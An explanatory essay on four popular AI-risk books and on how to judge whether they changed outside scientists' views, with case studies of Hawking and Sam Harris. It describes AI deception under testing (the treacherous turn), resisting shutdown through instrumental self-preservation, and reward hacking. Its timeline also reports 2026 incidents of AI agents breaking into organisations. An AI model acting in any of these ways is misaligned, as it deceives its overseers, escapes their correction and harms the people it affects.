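# Popular books on AI risk and their influence on scientists outside AI

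## What do the four books argue, and for whom were they written?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. For years people discussed it mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and internet forums. Four widely read books presented it to a general audience: *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *The Alignment Problem* (2020) by the writer Brian Christian, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at a research institute devoted to the subject.

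In books on AI risk, a superintelligence is a machine that outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Many readers of these books are scientists in other fields, such as biology, physics and economics. We can tell whether a book changed their minds only if we know what its author wanted them to believe, and the four books differ a good deal on this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, while Christian makes no sustained argument about extinction.

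### Superintelligence (2014)

Bostrom was a professor of philosophy at Oxford and director of the university's Future of Humanity Institute when he wrote *Superintelligence*. Oxford University Press, in its description of the book, also lists physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic in his background. The Press published the book in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). The Press calls it a New York Times bestseller but doesn't give its position on the list or the date.

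The Press calls the book "suitable for the general reader", since Bostrom explains his new terms. But Bostrom told the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that he had no real target audience and wrote for "an earlier version of myself". He had three aims: to draw attention to the problem, to break it into pieces that researchers could work on, and to give people a more realistic picture of the long-term future. The second aim explains why whole chapters compare designs for a safe machine, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions. A reader who came for a warning has to work through these chapters.

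The central argument runs as follows.

1. Machines with human-level general intelligence are possible, and have a fair chance of arriving by the middle of the century.
2. Such machines could help to design better machines, so ability might then rise very fast.
3. The first system to make this jump might gain a lead so large that it could shape the future alone.
4. Its final goal could be almost anything.
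5. Whatever the goal, staying in operation and gaining resources would help to achieve it.
6. Human beings depend on resources that the system could use, consist of usable matter themselves, and might try to interfere.
7. Unless someone has worked out beforehand how to control such a system or give it suitable goals, human extinction is therefore a plausible default outcome.

Step 2 is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability when AI systems improve AI systems. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, takes the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. For example, a laboratory's engineers might need a year to make their AI software noticeably better. Once the software could do their job as well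 as they do, the laboratory could run thousands of copies day and night. The next improvement might take a month, and the improved copies might find the one after that in a week.

In Bostrom's formula for the speed of this process, restated in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimization power" (the effort going into improvement) divided by "recalcitrance" (the difficulty of improving). With *I* for intelligence, *D* for effort and *R* for difficulty, this is d*I*/d*t* = *D*/*R*. If a fixed team of people supplies the effort and the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows linearly. If the machine takes over the work, *D* grows in proportion to *I*, and growth becomes exponential, with a constant doubling time. But if each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so that *R* grows in proportion to *I* too, growth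 is linear again. The speed therefore depends on how difficulty changes as machines improve, which no one has measured for machines of this kind. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate rise is likely enough to prepare for, though he does not rule out a slow one.

Bostrom opens with some economic history. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom tells his readers that he places little weight on this pattern, and his argument does not rest on it.

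Step 4 depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) set it out in a journal article, *The Superintelligent Will*, two years before the book. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill does not determine what the ends are. Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. The idea is not contradictory, though such a person would be very odd. A machine did not evolve among people, so it need not share any human motive.

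Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent being could still have a goal as pointless as counting grass. Some object that such a being would see the pointlessness, or would discover moral truths and act on them. He answers that even if such truths exist and move whoever grasps them, a system could be superb at planning and still be unable to grasp them. He admits some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with a strong wish to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only what is possible, not how likely engineers are to build a machine with a bad goal. To argue about likelihood, Bostrom needs the further claim that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, is easier to build into a machine than human values are.

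Step 5 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. Bostrom names five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive improvement, better technology and more resources. The designers of the machine that calculates pi could have trouble switching it off even if it has no fear of death, because it calculates no digits while off. More computers mean more digits, so it would never have enough. Modest goals may not prevent this. Bostrom considers a machine told to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on gathering resources to keep checking the count, as long as nothing else it could do scored higher. But he says the pull towards unlimited expansion is strongest for a system with no rivals and easy ways to get resources, and he concedes that competition among several powerful systems complicates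 the reasoning in ways nobody yet understands well.

Bostrom argues that good behaviour in a closed test environment does not show that a machine is safe to release, because behaving well under test is useful to friendly and unfriendly systems alike. He calls this argument the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the system is weak, it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it becomes capable enough to use a more reliable method, which is to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. No earlier test would have shown the danger, because the goal and the intended behaviour coincided at that stage. A drawback of the argument is that it also weakens any evidence that could count in a machine's favour.

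Bostrom hedges both parts of his thesis. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, presents it as the claim that an intelligence explosion is "a serious possibility" and that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of one. Bostrom also gives extremely good outcomes a significant chance. He mainly recommends research on how to confine a machine and how to give it acceptable goals. He also recommends cooperation between AI projects and an effort to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

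### Human Compatible (2019)

Russell works in the field he criticises. He studied physics at Oxford, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, and teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used at over 1,300 universities in 118 countries, according to the biography in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Viking published *Human Compatible* in the United States on 8 October 2019, and Allen Lane published it in Britain. That day, Russell's research centre, CHAI, described the book in *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019) as his account of why he had come to see his own discipline as an existential threat. He wrote it for people without technical training and put the explanations of search, logic, probability and machine learning in appendices.

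His target is what he calls the standard model of AI. As he explains in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the early field needed a definition of intelligence and settled on one close to the economist's idea of rationality. On that definition, the better a machine is at choosing actions that should bring about its goals, the more intelligent it is. People supply the objective and the machine does the rest. Russell thinks this was a mistake at the foundations, and he reasons roughly like this:

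1. Under the standard model, a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have given it.
2. People cannot write down everything they care about, completely and correctly.
3. A machine that pursues an incomplete objective will sacrifice whatever the objective omits, if doing so raises its score.
4. A machine with a fixed objective also has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or correcting it.
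5. The more capable the machine, the more damage steps 3 and 4 can do.
6. Progress in AI under the standard model therefore leads towards a loss of human control, and the field should give the model up.

Russell illustrates steps 2 and 3 with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food and his family. He also imagines a powerful system told to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a fast chemical method that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, because its objective leaves out people's need to breathe. For step 4, he describes a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but disabling its off switch serves the objective, because it cannot fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off. This is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

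AI and Faith, an interfaith organisation concerned with the ethics of AI, quotes Russell's explanation of why nobody worried earlier. He says fixed objectives worked well "when the machines were stupid" and could affect little. A programmer who got the objective wrong could turn the machine off, repair it and try again. The Future of Life Institute's page for *Human Compatible* quotes Russell as saying that a wrong objective in a machine more intelligent than people would set up a kind of chess match that humanity would not win.

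Russell's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. He says his complaint already applies to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, whose objective is to get clicks. They can get more clicks by showing users what they like, or by gradually changing users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. He suspects that people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. He bases this argument on how such algorithms learn, so it is more useful for showing how a fixed objective could go wrong even with simple machines than for measuring how much harm has followed.

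Russell also thinks that AI still needs several breakthroughs before it exceeds human ability in general, which leaves time to change course. He believes that such a change can avert the catastrophe. Penguin Random House, in its description of *Human Compatible*, says this requires rethinking AI "from the ground up". Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people prefer and so have reason to defer to them.

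### The Alignment Problem (2020)

Christian is a writer who studied computer science and philosophy at Brown University and later took a master's degree in poetry. W. W. Norton published *The Alignment Problem*, his third book, in October 2020. *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2020) quotes him saying that the book took four years of research. Much of that research consisted of interviews with people who build and study machine-learning systems, and the book is closer to reportage than to argument. It assumes no technical training.

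Christian's subject is systems "that learn from data without being explicitly programmed", in his words as *The Alignment Problem*, an overview by the designer Jorge Arango, quotes them. His three parts, "Prophecy", "Agency" and "Normativity", deal in turn with systems that classify and predict, systems that learn to act from rewards, and systems that learn from people. One can still set the thread of it out in steps:

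1. Companies and public bodies increasingly let machine-learning systems make decisions that people used to make, or that programmers used to write into explicit rules.
2. Such a system learns whatever its data and rewards contain, including what its makers failed to notice.
3. The results include biased systems, systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and systems that score well on the wrong measure.
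4. People often cannot state what they want but can demonstrate it, or recognise it when they see it, and machines can learn from that.
5. Researchers have made real progress on these lines, with a good deal still unsolved.

The first topic is bias. In *The Alignment Problem*, Christian writes that face-recognition software may work well for one race or sex and be "wildly inaccurate" for another, a phrase Publishers Weekly quotes in its review. Joy Buolamwini, one of the researchers he follows, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women but under one per cent of lighter-skinned men. A main cause was that the photographs chosen for training and testing showed far more lighter-skinned people than darker-skinned people, and far more men than women.

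The example of opacity comes from medicine. In the 1990s researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network built by the computer scientist Rich Caruana was the most accurate. A simpler model, whose rules people could read, had learned from the same records that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was in the records because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. Caruana advised against using his network because it had presumably learned the same rule, and he could not tell what similar rules it had also learned.

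The book's discussion of misspecified rewards comes closest to Russell's complaint. Researchers at OpenAI, an AI company, trained a program to play a motorboat racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points went with winning. Instead, the program drove in circles in a lagoon where targets kept reappearing. It crashed and caught fire, but scored higher than it would have by finishing the race.

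The hopeful part of Christian's book is about machines that learn from people. In one experiment he describes, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated figure and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, the figure could do a backflip, even though no one had written a definition of one and probably no one could have written a good one.

*The Alignment Problem* does discuss existential risk. Its cover text, as recorded in WorldCat, refers to "ethical and potentially existential risks" that arise when systems do not do what people want, and Christian reports the work of researchers who fear an existential catastrophe, including Russell. But he does not estimate the probability of extinction or give a step-by-step argument for expecting it. "Our ultimate conclusions need not be grim", he writes, in a line that appears in Book Marks' collection of reviews.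 His remedies are the techniques he reports on: more representative data, models that people can inspect, and learning from human demonstrations and judgements.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025)

Yudkowsky has no degree and taught himself. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and he has written about the dangers of superintelligence for most of the time since. Soares, the institute's president, studied computer science and economics and worked as a software engineer at Google. Both men signed a 2023 open letter warning of extinction from AI, according to Page-A-Day's description of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Little, Brown published the book in the United States on 16 September 2025. It is written in a more popular style than the other three. Chapters open with parables,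 the middle part follows a fictional company whose AI escapes and ends humanity, and the authors put longer, more technical answers on a website.

The book sold well immediately. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), an unofficial archive, lists it as a new entry at number 8 for the week of 5 October 2025. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's ideas have long had a following, gives the same position on the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list and number 7 for print and e-books combined.

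The authors argue in these steps:

1. Engineers grow modern AI systems; they do not design them piece by piece.
2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks produces a system that steers persistently towards outcomes, as if it wanted them.
3. The outcomes it ends up steering towards will not be the ones its makers intended.
4. Almost no such outcome, pursued to the limit by a superintelligence, leaves room for human beings.
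5. In a conflict with a superintelligence, humanity would lose.
6. Engineers could not learn from the first failure, because no one would be left to try again.
7. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and present understanding, everyone dies.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe step 1 with the phrase "grown, not crafted." A programmer who writes ordinary software can say what each line is for. To train an AI system, programmers write a procedure that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, bringing the output a little closer each time to what the training rewards. The finished system consists of those numbers. Nobody chose them individually, and nobody can tell from reading them what the system will do in a new situation. Caruana had the same kind of trouble with his pneumonia network, and Christian treats it as something researchers are learning to overcome.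 Yudkowsky and Soares think understanding is far behind capability and is not catching up fast enough.

Step 3 matters most, and it depends heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but instead of a desire to do that, it gave them desires that happened to serve that end in the conditions of the time, such as a taste for sugar when sweetness was a sign of energy. When conditions changed, people invented contraception and sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. The authors expect the same of AI training. It rewards behaviour, and many different inner goals would produce the same good behaviour during training, so they expect the system to depart from what its developers intended once it has new options. In their view, an AI that seems helpful now is weak evidence against this, for much the same reason as in Bostrom's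 treacherous turn.

Evolution is a single example, and unlike natural selection, a breeder or an engineer can watch the process and correct it. The authors reply that correction works only on behaviour people can see, in systems weak enough to correct. Anyone who thinks our ability to inspect and retrain AI systems will keep pace as the systems scale up has a reason to stop at step 3.

They are far more confident than Bostrom and explain their confidence by separating easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, for example, even though no one can predict where each molecule will go. They do not claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people, and offer their story only as one way it might happen.

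*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that no safety technique is close to good enough, and calls for what Penguin, its British publisher, describes as "an immediate halt" to AI development. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, so under an international treaty, the signatories would gather those chips in places that inspectors can monitor. Because nobody knows how much computing power is safe, the book suggests a low limit, with no one owning more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international supervision. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient methods, since these would let people do more with fewer chips. If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored warnings, the other powers would have to be willing to use force, including a strike on the data centre.

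### How the four compare

| Book | How certain is catastrophe? | Remedy | Technical knowledge assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | A plausible default if superintelligence comes before anyone can control it; very good outcomes also possible | Research on control and on machine goals; cooperation between projects | Little about AI, but patience with abstract argument and a few formulas |
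| *Human Compatible* | A serious danger if machines with fixed objectives keep getting more capable; avoidable | A new foundation for AI design | None in the main text |
| *The Alignment Problem* | No estimate; existential risk is one possibility among other harms | Better data, models people can inspect, learning from people | None |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | A treaty that halts development | None |

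A reader can accept one of these cases and reject another. Someone who thinks that improving AI gets harder as fast as AI gets better has reason to reject Bostrom's sudden explosion and the single dominant machine that would follow from it, but Russell's objection to fixed objectives doesn't depend on speed. Someone who doubts that trained systems have goals in any serious sense will reject the second step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but that doubt doesn't reduce the danger to Caruana's asthmatic patients. A scientist who read Christian and now worries about hospital software may have changed their mind about AI without changing their view of extinction.

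## What would show that a book changed a scientist's mind?

A book changed a scientist's mind if the scientist held one view before reading it, held another afterwards, and would not have changed views without it. Published evidence rarely covers all three conditions. Suppose a biologist praises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in public. She may have agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares for years, or changed her mind a month earlier because of something in the news.

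### Five kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence is an endorsement, meaning praise written for a book's cover or publicity, as several people did for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. It shows that they were willing to put their name to the book, but not what they thought before reading it, and publishers have good reason to ask people who already agree. For example, the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book on AI by the physicist Max Tegmark, calling its subject "the most important conversation of our time". But Hawking and Tegmark had published a joint warning about AI three years earlier, so the book can't have converted Hawking to that concern.

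A favourable review is better evidence, because reviewers normally read the whole book and have to explain what they accept. A review might show, for example, that a physicist accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis but doubts the intelligence explosion. However, a reviewer can admire an argument and still reject its conclusion, and many reviewers never mention what they thought before reading the book.

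Some scientists make a public statement after a book appears, for instance by signing an open letter. Such a statement is stronger evidence of what they believe about AI than a book review, since a reviewer may only be judging the book. But it is weaker evidence that they read the book, and unless they name it, we know only that the statement came later.

A change is credited when a person says that a named book altered their view. Their statement connects the book to the belief, but it relies on their memory of the earlier view and their judgement of what changed it. We also need to ask what kind of change they mean, because a chemist who had never thought about AI and formed an opinion while reading Russell did not reverse an earlier one.

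The strongest evidence is a scientist's statement that a book changed her mind, together with a dated record of her earlier view, such as an article or an interview. If our biologist wrote in June 2025 that talk of extinction was science fiction, and wrote in November that Yudkowsky and Soares had persuaded her otherwise, we would not have to rely on her memory of what she used to think. We would still have to consider what else happened between June and November, though a shorter gap would leave fewer other explanations.

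### Why people's own accounts can mislead

Psychologists have found that people can be sincere and still wrong about why they think or act as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the evidence and argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that people, when asked for a reason, infer one from general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a response.

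In a 1966 experiment, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people electric shocks of increasing strength. Beforehand, they gave some participants a placebo pill and said it would cause a pounding heart, irregular breathing and trembling hands, which are the usual effects of a shock. They expected these people to blame the pill for the symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. The people who took the pill accepted four times as much current as those who could blame only the shocks. When asked why he had taken so much, a typical participant said he didn't really know, then suggested that building radios as a boy had got him used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the interviewer explained the theory, participants typically thought that many people would react that way but that they themselves hadn't.

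In an older experiment, from 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked about the room, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." One participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

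A scientist explaining why she worries about AI could make the same kind of mistake. A serious book is a respectable and memorable reason for changing one's mind, so she may name one even if a colleague's remark or a month of using a chatbot influenced her more. Still, Nisbett and Wilson expect such reports to be right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, and a book that takes a week to read is both. But the book would be just as conspicuous and plausible if it had not influenced her.

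Other psychologists disputed their conclusion. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review selective and incomplete, and argues that participants could have been responding to cues about what the experimenter wanted. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports in 1984 as "a rich source of data, combinable with other data", in a passage quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*. Even if they are right, it makes sense to look for a second source. The experiments also concerned influences that participants had little reason to notice, so they don't show how often scientists are wrong about a book's influence on them.

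People also misremember what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that George Goethals and Richard Reckman published in 1973. The researchers asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later they put the students into discussion groups. Each group had three students who agreed about busing and a fourth who was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared persuasive arguments for the other side.

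After the discussions, students who had opposed busing were much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it now opposed it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers, reminding them that these were on file and would be checked. Students in a comparison group recalled theirs accurately. But the former supporters of busing remembered having been against it, and on average they remembered stronger opposition than the original opponents did. None of the students who had taken part in a discussion said it had changed their position. Many said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought.

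Goethals and Reckman's subjects were teenagers facing a determined opponent in a small group, and a scientist reading alone may remember old views better. But if scientists also misremember their old views as matching their new ones, a physicist who says he has always worried about AI may have dismissed the subject in 2013. A count of scientists who credit a book with changing their minds would miss him. Goethals and Reckman did not test for the opposite error, in which people exaggerate their old doubts to make a better story. A dated record of what the scientist thought before reading would expose either error.

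### Did *Superintelligence* influence Stephen Hawking?

Writers often say that Bostrom's book influenced Hawking. According to a review on the website Doof Media, the book led people including Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stuart Russell to start talking about AI safety, working on it or giving money to it. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, writes more cautiously that distinguished physicists such as Hawking "have echoed its warning".

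Hawking's concern became widely known through an article he wrote with Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) started from a new Hollywood film and warned that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. The Independent published the article on 1 May 2014, but a version was already circulating by 22 April, when the blogger Eugene Wei quoted it in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The British hardback of Bostrom's book is dated 3 July, nine weeks after The Independent published the article.

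The published book therefore cannot have caused the article. It also cannot have led Russell to start talking about the danger, since he signed the same article. In the text printed in The Independent, the authors mention neither Bostrom nor his book, and they credit the idea of machines that repeatedly improve themselves to I. J. Good. They do list Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute among four non-profit organisations doing serious research on the subject, and the institute described this as a citation of its work.

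Hawking's concern was also much older than the article. Carrell (2001) reported in *Hawking* on 2 September 2001 that Hawking had told the German magazine Focus that computers might come to dominate the world. Some newspapers garbled the interview, so the website KurzweilAI.net asked him for his original words, which Angelica (2001) relayed in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. Hawking had compared genetic engineering, which takes about 18 years to show results, with computers, which double their speed and memory every 18 months. He concluded, "There is a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over." He wanted direct connections between computers and the brain, so that machines would add to human intelligence. In a later Financial Times interview, which the Oxford Martin School excerpts in *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he repeated the comparison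 with genetic engineering in nearly the same words. He also warned about AI that could design improvements to itself.

Bostrom may still have influenced Hawking in other ways. He had published the orthogonality thesis in a journal in 2012, and he advised Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to The New Republic's *The Scientists Preparing for The Apocalypse*. A Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy notice dated 6 May 2014 lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of the centre's advisory board. Hawking could have met Bostrom's ideas there or through his co-authors, or seen a draft of the book. He could also have read the book after July and become more worried. All of this is possible, but the order of events isn't evidence for any of it. Khatchadourian's "echoed" is fair if it means only that Hawking later gave a similar warning. It does not show that he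 changed his mind, because he had already expressed the concern that the book supposedly gave him in a 2001 interview.

### Other causes and their dates

Hawking's case is easy to settle because the article came out before the book. When a scientist speaks about AI risk after a book is published, we have to check what else had happened by then. The main events are listed below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
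| January 2014 | Google has just bought the AI company DeepMind for about $650 million |
| 2 August 2014 | Elon Musk recommends *Superintelligence* on Twitter and calls AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons |
| January 2015 | At a conference in Puerto Rico, almost all the participants sign an open letter supporting research on AI safety |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and millions of people try a capable chatbot for the first time |
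| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signs it |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, makes public that he has left Google and can speak freely about the dangers |
| 30 May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio and many others sign a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
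| July 2026 | AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, break into the AI company Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses other break-ins by its models |

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes how the first of these events affected him. He visited DeepMind's London offices in January 2014, soon after the sale and five months before Bostrom's book was published. Seeing so many talented people at work gave him "a visceral feeling that success was a real possibility". Two days later he left the Science Museum in tears, wondering whether people were making themselves obsolete. He had worried about powerful technology since he was fourteen, and he was already planning the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded that year.

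Some rival causes of a scientist's change of mind are partly effects of a book. Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence* prompted Tegmark to contact him, and at the Puerto Rico conference Musk announced a donation to safety research, which Tegmark puts at $10 million. If the conference persuaded a scientist who hadn't read the book, the book might still have influenced them indirectly, but not by changing a reader's mind.

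A scientist who read *Superintelligence* in 2015 and said the next year that it had changed their view did so long before ChatGPT, but one who read it the same year and first said so in June 2023 had also seen ChatGPT and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio. *Human Compatible* came out about three years before ChatGPT and *The Alignment Problem* about two, so there was less time when their effect would have been easy to separate from these later influences.

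The events of 2022 and 2023 may have changed scientists' minds before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. An article from 2021 in which a scientist dismisses the danger therefore proves little, and we would want a record of the scientist's views from shortly before publication. A change announced after mid-July 2026 may instead be a response to the AI security incidents disclosed that month. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

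### Who counts as an outside scientist?

An outside scientist is a researcher whose main work is in a natural, medical, social or mathematical science other than AI. Of the four men who signed the 2014 article, Hawking counts because he worked on gravity and Wilczek because he worked on the strong nuclear force, but Russell does not because his field is AI.

Tegmark is harder to classify because he is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, "a leading advocate for research on AI safety". A trained scientist who now works mainly as an advocate or writer is a borderline case, as are philosophers and computer scientists outside AI. Musk and Gates are businessmen, so they fall outside the question.

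A book could move someone across this boundary. If a physicist read Bostrom and then left physics to become a campaigner, we might label them "borderline" even though they were an outside scientist when they read the book. In such cases we need to know the person's job at the time they read it.

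## Which scientists say that Superintelligence changed their minds?

### Sam Harris

Sam Harris began speaking publicly about the dangers of AI within months of the publication of *Superintelligence*, and he has described several times how this came about. He has a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of California, Los Angeles, according to the biography that accompanies his TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* But he works as an author and podcaster and made his name with books on religion and morality, so he was already a borderline case as a scientist when *Superintelligence* came out.

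We know Harris's earlier view only from his own recollection. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated and badly garbled transcript of a spoken commentary, he says that he had not spent much time on progress in AI or its implications. When his friend Elon Musk said that AI might be a greater threat than nuclear weapons, many people thought Musk was exaggerating wildly. Harris took the remark more seriously because he knew how closely Musk follows technical detail, but he "wasn't quite sure" what he thought. He therefore formed an opinion about AI where he had hardly had one before, rather than reversing one.

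Musk then brought him to the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, a closed meeting of AI researchers and people worried about their work. Harris was struck by how soon they expected things to happen. In public discussion, he says, people usually put anything frightening 50 to 100 years away. At the conference almost nobody did, and even researchers who saw no need to slow down conceded that five to ten years could bring alarming progress. When he came home, the website Edge was publishing answers to its annual question for scientists and other intellectuals, which that year was about thinking machines. He wrote a short essay, "distilling what my view now was".

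Harris thus credits a friend and a conference, and doesn't mention Bostrom's book when he tells the story. His later remarks are consistent with this account. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, a 2018 conversation transcribed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he reminds Yudkowsky that they first met in Puerto Rico, and calls the conference there the first discussion of AI safety he was aware of. The programme notes for the interview *Sam Harris on threat of AI, chasm btwn insiders & public* (2017) trace his interest to "an initial conversation with Elon Musk", though the wording is the programme's, not his.

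The essay is the earliest dated record of his view. Edge's page for Harris (2015), *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, is dated June, but according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, nearly 200 people submitted their answers in January. That puts the essay within weeks of the conference.

Harris argues that brains show matter can have general intelligence, so a suitable computer could too. He says such a machine would never be merely "human level", because computers already far exceed people at memory and calculation. He imagines a computer no smarter than a team of Stanford researchers but a million times faster, which would do roughly 20,000 years of work in a week. He asks how likely it would be to keep taking directions from people.

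Harris names neither Bostrom nor his book, but some of the essay resembles it. He puts quotation marks around "the control problem," Bostrom's term for the difficulty of making a superintelligent machine do what people want. He also asks what a superintelligence might do to ensure its survival and its access to computing power, both examples of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. The machine that thinks a million times faster also appears in *Superintelligence*, where it does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

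However, Yudkowsky had imagined a mind accelerated a million times in a chapter of the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He and Bostrom were both in Puerto Rico, where Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom led a session. Harris could have picked up all these ideas in conversation or from the talks. He also departs from *Superintelligence* on one point. He expects that a true general AI "would probably acquire new values", whereas Bostrom argues that a capable agent would try to keep its final goals. If Harris had read the book by then, he had not adopted its whole argument.

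He almost certainly knew of the book, because Edge's question mentioned it. In the prompt, as MIRI quotes it, Edge wrote that AIs that achieve "Superintelligence", with Bostrom's name in brackets, could pose existential risks. All the contributors answered the same prompt, so a scientist who brought up Bostrom may simply have been responding to it.

Harris went on to campaign about the risks of AI. In his 2016 TED talk, which has had more than five million views, he said that most people "seem unable to marshal an appropriate emotional response" to the danger (quoted in Davey, 2016, *Sam Harris TED Talk*, Future of Life Institute). He compared our position to that of ants, which people don't hate but destroy when they get in the way. He also argued that machines will eventually surpass us unless we stop improving computers altogether, and that only a disaster could make us stop.

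By 2018 Harris certainly knew the book. He tells Yudkowsky that intelligence may extend as far above the cleverest human as we are above chimpanzees, and adds that he is sure Bostrom made the point "somewhere in his book *Superintelligence*". He then asks whether Bostrom came up with the story of the AI that turns everything into paperclips, and Yudkowsky replies that, as far as he knows, he came up with it himself. Harris had also moved closer to Bostrom's view of machine goals by this time. He says that no goals will arise in these systems except those people put there, which is not what he wrote in 2015. *Superintelligence* may have refined an opinion he had formed at the conference, but so could Yudkowsky, whose earlier book Harris had also read.

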